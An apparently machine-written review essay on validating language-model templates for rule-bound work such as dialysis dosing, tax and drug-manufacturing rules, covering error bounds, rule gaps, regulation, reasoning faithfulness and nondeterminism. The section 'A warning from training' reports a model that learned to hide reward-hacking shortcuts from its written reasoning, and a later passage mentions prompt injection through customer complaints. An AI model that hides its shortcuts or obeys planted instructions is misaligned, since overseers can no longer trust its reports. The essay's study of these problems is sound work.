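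The program must identify which row contains which quantity before it can run the check, but companies label their tables differently. PROVE can use a language model to match the labels to standard terms, while code makes every numerical decision.

The team generated ten sets of reports for an invented cancer trial and planted 15 errors in each. When the labels matched the program's vocabulary, every automated version found all the errors. After the team reworded the labels, the version that required exact matches found 47.4% of the errors on average, while the version that used GPT-5.2 to match labels found 99.3%. Seven biostatisticians, who each spent 15 minutes to an hour on one set, found 46.7%.

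These figures cover only types of error for which PROVE already had a check, and Lu and colleagues caution that real reports contain others. PROVE also passes its findings to a human reviewer and has no step for repairing errors or abstaining. But every automated version used the same numerical checks, so the improvement came from the model's ability to recognize different wordings.

### One repair, then no answer

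CLEAR-Med, a system for answering questions about patient databases, handles failed checks more strictly. In *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis*, Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues (2026) applied CLEAR-Med to the records of 532 newborns with brain injury caused by a lack of oxygen.

One model translates a question into a database query, runs it and drafts an answer. Code then checks things like units, arithmetic and whether the query used the right group of patients. If the draft passes, a model from another company reviews it. The system can accept the draft or ask for one repair, which means writing and running a new query. If the second attempt also fails, the system abstains.

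Dehkalani and colleagues prove that every answer the system releases satisfies all the properties its code checks. The proof is short because the system releases an answer only after every check has passed. It assumes that the checks are correct, and it does not cover clinical judgments that nobody has written as code.

So far, Dehkalani and colleagues have measured only the first model's drafts. They asked 25 questions five times each, and 83 of the 125 drafts (66.4%) were correct, compared with 15 (12.0%) for ChatGPT without database tools. All the simple counts were right, but only 30% of the comparisons between groups were. The full procedure would have to catch the 42 wrong drafts without rejecting too many of the correct ones. The team has not yet evaluated the validation and abstention stages, so the repair and abstention rates are unknown. The dialysis system's default to clinician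 review is also untested, because its published test never triggered it.

### What is left for the model

Each case in the dialysis test has six clean values, and code can apply the whole rule to them, so the language model is largely unnecessary there.

The objection is weaker when the facts are in ordinary text. The tax rules were complete, but they could not run until someone had translated the descriptions of the taxpayers. PROVE's numerical checks were also complete, but without a language model they missed half the errors once the labels changed.

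Some rules also contain terms that code can't evaluate. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. It clearly covers cars, but people can reasonably disagree about toy cars or bicycles. Hart called this open texture. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) distinguishes questions that leave no room for interpretation, such as deadlines and tax calculations, from open-textured ones, such as whether a measure is proportionate.

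A specialist can sometimes define a vague term in advance so that code can apply the rule. The dialysis protocol, for example, limits a "gradual" fall in hemoglobin to 0.5 g/dL a week. The drawback is a sharp cutoff, since falls of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to different actions even though the patients are nearly identical.

In law, replacing a vague term with a fixed number may defeat the term's purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to let courts decide case by case, and argues that such terms can't be broken down into well-defined factors. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about "good faith" and "material". It considers tax, financial regulation and data protection suitable for code, but not constitutional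 interpretation.

Court decisions can gradually narrow the uncertainty. Heydari and Leowald describe a court that classified a moped as a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court would have to treat an equally dangerous motorized scooter the same way. Whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle would still be open, because the first court never weighed the need to respond to emergencies.

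A developer could add a slot such as "Was the delay reasonable? [yes/no]" and let the model fill it. The program would then apply the rest of the rule correctly, but the outcome would depend on the model's free-form reasoning about the word "reasonable". Evidence on how well models make such judgments is limited. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models' interpretations of legal terms correlate somewhat with people's, but that the models sometimes give implausible answers when they must choose yes or no.

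The safer option is to have the program stop at that slot and pass the question to a person. Catala, a programming language for legislation, already makes some of these stopping points explicit. Each rule has a general case and a list of exceptions. If one exception applies, the program returns that exception's result. If two apply, it reports a conflict, and if neither the general case nor any exception applies, it reports a gap. A Catala version of the dialysis protocol would report a gap for the patient with a saturation of 15% and a ferritin of 500, because the published iron rules do not cover that case.

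Heydari and Leowald propose extending Catala so that software can also check the structure of open-textured arguments. For a test of proportionality, the software would confirm that the argument covers every required step and mark where someone had to exercise judgment. They have not tested the proposal experimentally. Even if it works, two arguments that reach opposite conclusions could both pass the check.

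## What checking a template in advance establishes

A developer could call a template "pre-validated" after any of four very different checks.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | The template states the rule correctly, with every exception the reviewer knows of | Whether a model will follow the template |
| A minimum score on sample cases | The model and template together usually give the right answer on similar cases | How they handle rare exceptions |
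| A logical check of the rules | Every possible case gets exactly one action | Whether the action is right, and whether the model carries it out |
| Repeated tests after each change | The change has not broken any of the tested cases | Anything the tests do not include |

Yang and colleagues used the second check on a random 20% of their data. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues had two kidney specialists compare 300 answers with the protocol, which is also a test on sample cases. They acknowledge that a program could have made the same comparison and that the specialists' expertise added little. Experts are more useful for reviewing the rules themselves. If a protocol contains the wrong ferritin limit, the reference answers based on it will be wrong too, so only someone who knows the correct limit is likely to notice.

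### How much review a drafted template needs

Specialists at Stanford answer written questions from primary care doctors. For each common condition, a template lists the history, test results and medications that the doctor should send. In *Asking the Right Questions*, McCoy, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write such templates given only the specialty and the condition's name. They collected 145 templates written by Stanford specialists, used 20 to tune the prompts and compared the models' drafts with the other 125.

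OpenAI's o3 included 92.2% of the specialists' items, the highest share of the six models, but it listed 2.58 times as many items as the specialists did. The researchers also had a model rank the items in each draft by importance, then kept only as many of the top items as the specialist's version contained. After this cut, o3's share fell to 60.4%, while Kimi K2's fell only from 78.2% to 69.5%. The models did best in fields that depend on laboratory values, such as nephrology (97.4%), and much worse in psychiatry (61.5%) and pain medicine (68.2%).

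o3 also did the grading, including that of its own drafts. This could have biased the comparison, but three physicians fully agreed with 94.1% of the matches they checked. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may write better drafts.

The team also had o3 write templates for 20 new conditions. Doctors on the team judged 475 of the 494 required items appropriate and added 24 that were missing. They considered an average of 18 items per template necessary, whereas the templates written by specialists averaged 8. The two sets covered different conditions, but the gap was also large within neurology (23.6 against 11.6). McCoy and colleagues point out that the specialists had been told to keep their templates short enough for busy doctors. Without that instruction, reviewers tend to keep most of a draft.

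The 24 additions matter more for rule-bound work than the unnecessary items do, because an unnecessary item wastes some of a doctor's time, but a missing one can be an exception to a hard rule. A reviewer who checks only the items already listed will not find the missing ones.

### What 300 successes out of 300 prove

The dialysis template followed the protocol in all 300 test cases. If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, and the test cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* cases is

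P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%. For 300 cases,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%, at which a clinic network making 10,000 such decisions a year would have 50 failures. Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives almost the same bound, so a developer would need about 3,000 successes in a row to lower the bound to 0.1%.

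The bound also applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. About a third of the dialysis test cases were boundary or conflict cases. A real clinic would probably have fewer of these, so its failure rate might be lower. But someone would also have to find the six values in each patient's record, and this untested step could add errors.

The same test gives a looser bound for any smaller group of patients. If 100 of the 300 cases were boundary or conflict cases, the bound for those cases alone is about 3%. For a particular combination of values with 20 test cases, it is about 14%.

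### A high score that hides a failed exception

A template can omit an exception that covers 5% of cases, as the earlier template omitted the ferritin check, and still score 95%. That score is enough to pass most accuracy thresholds, even though the template fails every case the exception covers.

A small sample may not include the exception. In a random sample of 40 cases, about the number of body-shaping texts that Yang and colleagues used for filtering, an exception that applies to 5% of cases would be absent about one time in eight (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). The template with the exception would then do no better than the one without it.

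When many templates are filtered, some will also pass by luck. A template that is right half the time has about a 13% chance of scoring 60% or more on 40 cases. If a model wrote 50 such templates, about seven would pass a 60% threshold. Yang and colleagues seem to have avoided reporting inflated scores by measuring final accuracy on other texts, but a developer who skipped that step would overestimate the library's quality.

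It is better to test the exception separately. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails in less than 5% of exceptional cases, a developer needs to test 59 of them without a failure. Finding that many by random sampling would mean drawing about 1,200 cases, so looking for them deliberately is much less work.

Draft European guidance on AI in drug manufacturing takes this approach. Under *Annex 22* of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectors, a company would divide possible inputs into subgroups, such as types of defect. It would then test enough cases from each to support a statistical conclusion. But testers can create subgroups only for exceptions they know about, so this method still depends on someone having read the rules carefully.

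### Gaps and conflicts in the anemia rules

A logical check examines the rules directly instead of sampling cases. If C₁ to Cₙ are the conditions of the rules, the check has two parts:

1. For every possible case, at least one of C₁ to Cₙ is true.
2. If two conditions are true for the same case, their rules give the same action.

A program can check a dosing protocol for every possible combination of lab values, even though the combinations are endless. Every value between two neighboring limits leads to the same result, so one test per combination of ranges is enough. The table applies this to the iron rules that Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues published, using the ranges from their test.

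| Transferrin saturation | Ferritin below 200 | 200–800 | 801–1,200 | Above 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 200 mg at five treatments | No action given | No action given | Stop iron |
| 20–29% | No action given | 100 mg weekly | 100 mg every 4 weeks | Stop iron |
| 30–35% | No action given | No action given | 100 mg every 4 weeks | Stop iron |
| Above 35% | No action given | No action given | Stop iron | Stop iron |

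The rules specify no action for seven of the 16 combinations. A patient with a saturation of 15% and a ferritin of 400 falls into one of these, as did the earlier patient with a ferritin of 500. A template that copied the rules perfectly would recommend nothing, although the low saturation suggests that the patient may need iron.

The 300 test cases came from these same ranges, yet the specialists counted every answer as an exact match with the protocol. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues do not explain which iron action was correct for the seven combinations. The hospital's own protocol may contain rules that the paper leaves out, or the specialists may have accepted an answer such as "no change". Either way, the perfect score did not reveal the gap in the published rules.

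Two of the rules may also conflict. The weekly dose carries the safety note "Stop if ferritin > 800 ng/mL", but another rule gives 100 mg every four weeks when ferritin is between 801 and 1,200. A nephrologist would probably understand this as a switch from weekly to monthly iron, but a model could reasonably take the note as an instruction to stop iron altogether.

The published rules for the ESA, the drug that stimulates red blood cell production, have similar problems. Between hemoglobin levels of 10.8 and 12.0, they allow the clinic to reduce the dose or hold it, without specifying which. Between 12.0 and 12.5, they give no instruction unless hemoglobin is rising quickly.

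A developer can close every gap with a final rule that refers all remaining cases to a clinician. The template would then pass the logical check, but the clinic would still need to decide what to do for those patients. The check would also accept a ferritin limit wrongly set to 2,100 instead of 1,200, because the rule would still give each patient exactly one action.

### Designing steps that a program can check

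Checking the rules in advance does not establish how a model will fill in the template for a new patient. A developer can partly address this by designing each step so that a program can check it every time the model fills it in.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for chemistry in *From Answers to States*, with ChemCoTBench-V2, a benchmark of 5,620 problems. They collected free-form reasoning and used a language model to summarize the recurring steps. Chemists then kept only the steps that were meaningful, stable and checkable by a program. Each remaining step has a name, a short explanation and a value in a fixed form.

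In one task, the model counts the rings of a certain type in a molecule. It must state the total number of rings, the number that match and the number it rejects. Chemistry software counts the rings independently. It also checks that the number rejected equals the total minus the number that match, and that the final answer equals the number that match.

Eight models were tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In every group of tasks, they passed an average of at least 97% of the checks on whether they had filled in the template properly. But every calculation and chemical structure passed in only 64.8% of answers for editing molecules, 38.6% for predicting reactions and 31.0% for questions about a molecule's structure. This measure is strict, since one wrong value fails the whole answer.

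Models could reach a correct final answer through incorrect steps. When they had to decide whether two notations described the same molecule, 86.9% of their answers were right, but only 29.9% matched the reference at every step. A filter that checked only final answers would have counted all the right answers as successes.

The checking program has limits too. Guo and colleagues had three chemists judge the steps in a sample of 300 pieces of reasoning. The program's verdicts matched the chemists' majority verdict on 87.4% of the steps, while the chemists agreed with one another on 90.1%. Most of the mismatches were on tasks with several valid routes to an answer, where the program may reject a good step because it differs from the reference.

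Removing fields that a program can't check makes a template easier to verify, but it can also remove useful information. In a dialysis template, a program can verify that 1,350 is above 1,200, but not that a patient "tolerates iron well", which a doctor might want to consider.

### What ends a validation

A test result applies to the rule, template, model and type of case that were tested together. If any of these changes, the result may no longer hold.

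A changed rule is easy to miss because the old tests will still pass. If a hospital lowers its ferritin limit from 1,200 to 1,000, the outdated template will still match the outdated reference answers, so someone has to update both. McCoy and colleagues describe this upkeep as a major burden of a template library, which needs continuous updates as guidelines, specialists' expectations and hospital procedures change.

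A new model version can also invalidate a result, even if nobody has edited the template. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues ran all 300 cases on a single platform release, so their perfect score applies to that release. The developer may not know about a change, as when Claude Opus 4.6's error rate fell between March and April in tests by Simpson and colleagues.

The patients or documents can change while the software stays the same. In *Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making*, Bechmann and Albrechtsen (2026) recommend comparing new inputs with those used in validation and sending low-confidence cases to a person. They also recommend reassessing the system before a company uses it at another site or for another process, partly because the model may not handle the local language as well.

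Someone may also write an input to mislead the model, for example by including text in a customer complaint that the model treats as an instruction. Ordinary test results provide little evidence about this risk, because the 1% bound relies on future cases arising in the same way as the test cases, and an attacker can choose the one input in a million that causes a failure. Bechmann and Albrechtsen recommend screening for unusual inputs, especially those from outside the company.

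They see central control of shared components as an advantage because a company can apply the same quality standards at every site. But if a template in the shared library contains an error or is tampered with, every case that uses it is affected.

Repeating the tests after each change would catch many of these problems, but a library of 100 templates with 300 test cases each would require 30,000 runs for every model update. The developer also needs some new cases, because a template adjusted until it passes the same 300 cases has been fitted to them, and those successes no longer support the 1% bound. The draft Annex 22 addresses this by keeping test data away from the people who develop the model. Companies would also have to record which data they used, when and how many times.

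### What regulators ask for

Draft European rules for drug manufacturing would exclude even a very well-tested template system if a language model made critical decisions. In 2025, PIC/S and the European Commission consulted on Annex 22, a proposed addition to the good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for medicines. The draft covers only trained models that do not change during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For other uses, a qualified person must take responsibility for the output.

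The draft does not apply to explicitly programmed software, so a conventional rule engine would fall outside it. For the trained models it covers, the company must set the pass criteria before testing, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. After any change to the model, the system or the process, the company must assess whether to repeat the tests and justify any decision not to.

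The exclusion of language models may be dropped. *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page on its workshop of June 30 and July 1, 2026, reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing such models. The agency asked experts what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, the controls placed around a model, and how to keep those controls validated when the model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits to the models regardless of safeguards. The agency plans to publish Annex 22 in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting.

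The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already acted against a company that used AI-written documents without checking them. According to the FDA's April 2 warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the company had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. When inspectors pointed out that it had not validated its manufacturing process, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) describes this as the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improper reliance on AI.

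If the company resumes production, an authorized person in its quality unit must review and approve any AI output it uses to meet manufacturing rules. So a manufacturer that uses a model to write its procedure templates could not rely on an accuracy filter alone.

The first step for clinical software is to determine whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The agency's current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* summarizes the four criteria software must meet to avoid device regulation. Two of them require that the software support the clinician's judgment rather than replace it, and that the clinician be able to review the reasoning behind a recommendation. A template can help the clinician review that reasoning by displaying the patient's ferritin next to the limit and the rule.

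A system that recommends a single dose may still face uncertainty because, according to a National Law Review article, the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only clinically appropriate option.

If the software is a device, its developer can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the FDA's final guidance from August 2025, sets out the procedure. The developer lists the planned updates and the steps for testing and deploying them, as Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the developer can make those updates without a new submission if it follows the steps. In principle, this suits a template system whose developer expects to change models and repeat a fixed set of tests.

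The European Union's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which can include medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). At the June meeting recorded in the EMA minutes, the group asked Commission staff to analyze what the final text would mean for medicines regulation.

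## Whether models follow their templates and give the same answer twice

When a language model completes a template, its recommendation may not be based on the steps above it, though a clinician reading the template will probably assume it is. The model still has the whole patient record in its prompt when it writes the last line, so it can base the recommendation on the record and ignore the steps. If a reviewer then corrects a wrong ferritin value in step 1, the recommendation may not change.

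### Altering a step to see whether the answer changes

Researchers test faithfulness by interfering with the written steps. They alter, delete or contradict a step, let the model continue and check whether the answer changes. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of altering step i as

faithfulness of step i = log P(answer | question, original steps) − log P(answer | question, steps with step i altered)

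Suppose a model writes that ferritin is 1,350 ng/mL and gives "stop iron" a probability of 0.90. A researcher changes the written value to 1,150. If the probability of "stop iron" falls to 0.10, the score is ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.2. If it falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02, which means the answer hardly depended on that step.

Later steps can spoil the test because the model can recover the original value from them, for example if step 2 still states that 1,350 is above 1,200. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by corrupting one step and removing everything after it.

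An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the step, or it may have detected that the step contradicted the record and corrected the error without writing the correction down. The correction would be welcome in a clinic, but the written steps would still be a poor account of the decision.

### A perturbation audit of medical reasoning

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) applied such tests to multiple-choice medical exam questions from four benchmarks. (A different Xu led the work on EVADE-Bench.) The team tested nine ordinary open models, two open reasoning models and three commercial models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5). They used 30 kinds of edit, 17 to the written reasoning and 13 to the question, and collected about 364,000 answers.

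One edit changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B kept reasoning about the acute form and gave the same answer.

When an edit changed a patient's age or sex, reversed the severity or negated a finding, the team recorded whether the reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. The table shows the results for the eleven open models.

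| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 16.6% | 72.9% |

The team calls the 72.9% the chain-decoupling rate. It got this figure by searching for particular words, but a language model that judged the meaning of the reasoning instead gave a similar figure, 74.3%.

This figure is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it may seem. Two doctors reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. It was therefore usually reasonable to keep the answer, and a model might fairly leave out a new fact that made no difference. A dosing protocol allows a sharper test because raising ferritin from 1,150 to 1,250 must change the answer. When Shen and colleagues changed a decisive fact in this way, their trained model often failed to give the correct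 new action.

The team also damaged the reasoning itself. It removed the second half, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word, inserted a neutral sentence or swapped neighboring steps, and then had the model finish. Accuracy changed by at most 1.6 percentage points for 11 of the 14 models, and GPT-4o's stayed at 85%. The question was still in the prompt, so a model could solve it again without relying on the damaged text.

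The nine ordinary open models did about as well without written reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 points in favor of answering directly. This limits how far the audit's findings extend, because a model that can answer an exam question from memory doesn't depend on its written steps. In the planning puzzles of Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 did far better with thinking on than off, so the reasoning clearly mattered there. A protocol with several linked thresholds may be more like the puzzles than the exam.

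Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer, though they do not claim that it misleads the reader. The doctors also examined 75 answers that had changed after an edit and agreed that 10 of the changes were clinically harmful. In one, an edit to the patient's age or sex changed the answer to non-urgent, even though the patient had signs resembling sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The written reasoning may give a reviewer little warning of such a change.

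### Whether completed templates are more faithful

*Breaking the Chain* (2026), the most relevant experiment on structured steps, tested twelve models on four tasks, including grading with a rubric and checking claims against a table. Structured steps make the test more precise because each altered field has one correct consequence. For example, if a researcher changes a rubric item from "met" to "not met", the rubric determines the new grade.

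The paper concludes that the intermediate steps work as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators", meaning that a completed field affects the answer but does not reliably determine it. If a clinician corrected the ferritin field, the model might not correct the dose.

That result does not show whether reasoning is more or less faithful with a template than without one. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) comes close to a comparison. It analyzes a Qwen3 model's answers to mathematics problems with and without a prescribed format, in which every numbered step has fields for a subgoal, the reasoning and a result. However, it examines whether its measures of faithfulness also work on free-form text, not which format makes the model more faithful. No known experiment gives the same models the same rule-bound cases with and without a template and then alters the steps, so the claim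 that templates make reasoning more faithful has no direct support.

Changing the prompt may not help much. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge whether 100 short texts were positive or negative and scored how far each answer depended on individual steps. When a prompt made the model explain why every step was necessary, the model wrote more steps, but the score rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Another prompt, closer to a template, had the model list the signs of sentiment one by one. The score rose from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

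A developer can instead restrict what the model has access to when it answers. *CASE* (2026) combines training with masking, which hides parts of the text from the model, so that the question can affect the answer only through the written reasoning. A simpler version would give a fresh copy of the model only the completed slots and the rules, without the patient record. The copy could still misapply the rules. If code applies the rules to the slots, the decision is guaranteed to depend on the slots.

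### Checking each step with a logic solver

A reasoning step can be faithful, meaning that it did produce the answer, and still be wrong. For example, a model might write that 1,350 is below 1,200 and give iron for that reason. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this separate problem by checking whether each step follows logically from its premises.

The model writes each step in three parts: the facts and earlier conclusions it uses, any background knowledge it assumes, and a new conclusion. A language model translates the step into formal logic, and a solver tests it by assuming that the conclusion is false. For the iron rule, the test looks like this:

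1. Ferritin is 1,350.
2. If ferritin is above 1,200, iron must stop.
3. Assume that iron does not have to stop.

The three statements cannot all be true, so the conclusion "iron must stop" follows from the first two. The system also checks that the premises come from the case. If a step scores too low, the model receives a description of the failure and rewrites the step before continuing.

The team tested seven models on eight sets of problems, including SARA, the tax problems that Jurayj and colleagues used. The table gives the SARA results in percent, first with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting and then with LogicTrack.

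| Model | Correct answers | Steps that failed verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 → 73.2 | 32.6 → 10.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 59.9 → 68.8 | 37.7 → 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 → 63.6 | 39.1 → 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 → 69.5 | 42.4 → 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.8 → 68.4 | 39.3 → 20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.9 → 58.8 | 37.7 → 17.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 77.9 → 77.2 | 55.0 → 68.4 |

The share of unverified steps fell for six of the seven models, and accuracy rose for five. Gemini 2.5, the most accurate to begin with, lost less than a point of accuracy, but its share of unverified steps rose by 13 points. A correct step can go unverified if the translation fails or the solver is unable to decide.

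Most of the gain in accuracy did not require the solver. With GPT-4o mini, checking only whether the premises were acceptable raised accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 12.9 for the full method. The solver mattered much more for verifying the steps. Without it, 37.2% of steps remained unverified, more than with ordinary prompting.

LogicTrack's main weakness for domain rules is that it checks only the steps the model writes. Suppose a model reasons that standing orders continue, that this patient has a standing order for iron, and that the iron should therefore continue. If the formal version of the step contains only the general rule, the solver will accept it, because leaving out the ferritin exception does not make the inference invalid. A template with a required exception step would complement this checking, but Hu and colleagues did not test that combination. Their method also does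 not establish that the verified steps produced the final answer.

### A warning from training

Training a model to write acceptable reasoning can make the reasoning less informative. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's October 2026 safety report on the model of that name, describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which penalizing the model for earning rewards without properly doing the task also affected its written reasoning.

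Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that language about shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate.

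The figures measure the effect of training pressure, not what happens when a model fills in a template's fixed steps. They still matter to a developer who plans to train a model on completed templates, because rewarding steps that look compliant could teach the model to write "ferritin checked" whether or not the value affected its decision.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, found that leading models have little ability to control their private reasoning when prompted to. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at this than other models, so a template for that reasoning may work very differently from one model to the next.

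### The same words or the same decision

Repeatability can mean three things in practice. A system may return exactly the same text each time, or it may word its answer differently but always reach the same decision. It may also keep the same decision when someone describes the same case in other words. Clinics need this last property because two nurses will not write up a patient identically, although it is not strictly repeatability, since the input has changed.

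The same decision is much easier to achieve than the same text. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for its answer about the patient with ferritin of 1,350:

| Answer | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop IV iron" | 0.40 | Stop |
| "Discontinue IV iron" | 0.30 | Stop |
| "Give no more IV iron" | 0.25 | Stop |
| "Give 100 mg" | 0.05 | Continue |

Two runs produce the same text with probability 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.05² ≈ 0.32. They reach the same decision with probability 0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.91. A fixed answer list replaces the first three answers with a single permitted one, so differences in wording no longer matter.

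The list does not make runs agree if the model is likely to choose more than one of the listed actions. If it chooses "stop" 60% of the time and "continue" 40%, two runs agree with probability 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52, slightly above the 0.50 expected if both actions were equally likely.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

Developers often try to make a model repeatable by setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how strongly the software favors the most probable tokens. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, then

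P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the only possible tokens are "stop", with a score of 2, and "give", with a score of 1. The model chooses "stop" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but on commercial services it often doesn't.

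Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 = 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 = 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

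The calculations a model uses to generate text don't depend on which of a graphics chip's cores finishes first. In a test, the same matrix multiplication gave an identical result 1,000 times in a row. The lab therefore rejects a common explanation, that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, as the main cause of varying answers.

The order of the additions depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The software divides the work differently for small and large batches to keep all the cores busy. A hospital's request can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service.

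These differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, a small change can reverse their ranking. The text then continues from a different token, and everything after it can change.

The lab's remedy is software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to slides from UNC Charlotte, the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. With the new software, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

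A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could use this method, although doing so may leave some hardware idle when few requests arrive. A customer of a commercial service usually cannot choose the provider's software. The guarantee also ends if the chip or the software version changes, because either can alter the rounding, and a new model version can change much more than the rounding.

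### What repeated runs have found

In an October 2026 test, Suzuki repeatedly sent commercial services identical requests about documents on blood glucose meters. Wherever a service accepted these settings, Suzuki set the temperature and random seed to zero and fixed the output schema. The model had to choose a verdict from fixed labels, but most deployments still changed at least one verdict, so a fixed answer list is not enough to make decisions repeatable.

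Runs may disagree partly because they judge different evidence. In the request on which Claude Opus 5.5 gave three different verdicts, the requirement was that a study include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level for each meter. The run that answered "Satisfied" and the run that answered "Not satisfied" cited different studies in the same document. A template could require the model to name the study first, or a person could choose it, so that every run judged the same evidence.

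Models' answers seem to vary more on questions that call for judgment than on factual ones. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran a 44-question form eight times on one scientific paper with a DeepSeek model. The answers' average similarity in meaning between runs was 0.75 for questions about what data the paper used and 0.66 for all questions together. These scores don't show how many answers led to a different decision, but they support giving the model slots to fill with facts and leaving it as few judgments as possible.

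*LLM4Trust* (2026) found that lower temperatures made answers more consistent over five runs but had no clear effect on accuracy. Structured procedures can make answers less consistent, as they did for GPT-4.1 in Kopka and Feufel's study of medical advice.

A few matching runs are weak evidence that a model will keep giving the same answer. If a model departs from its usual decision 10% of the time, five runs will all agree in about 59% of tests (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A tester would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one departure. The dialysis template's perfect score came from one answer to each of 300 cases, so it does not measure repeatability.

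Rewording the input can also change a model's answer. Scores published by Xu and colleagues imply that edits meant to leave the clinical content intact, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, changed about 2% of Gemma-2-9B's answers and about 20% of Mistral-7B's. Both models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. The order of a fixed answer list may matter too, since shuffling the options lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 38.8 points. A developer should keep the order constant and test other orders before relying on the list.

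### Which designs make decisions repeatable

| Design | Same text | Same decision | Same decision after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template in the prompt, free wording | Unlikely for long answers | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Model chooses from a fixed answer list | Only in the answer field, if the choice is the same | Likely when one answer is clearly favored | Only if the choice survives the rewording |
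| Model extracts facts, code decides | Not guaranteed for any explanation | Yes, if the facts stay on the same side of every limit | Yes, if the model extracts equivalent facts |
| Code reads facts from database fields and decides | Yes, with fixed wording | Yes | The code does not read the wording |
| Any template, on a fixed model with batch-independent software, at temperature zero | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |

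Letting code decide makes the result less sensitive to small errors. If the model extracts a ferritin of 1,350 in one run and 1,305 in the next, the code stops iron both times. Small errors still matter near the limit, where 1,205 and 1,195 lead to different actions.

A developer can also save the first answer and return it whenever the same request arrives. This guarantees identical text, but if the first answer is wrong, every repeat will be wrong too. A reworded request would not match the saved request, so the model would have to generate a new answer.

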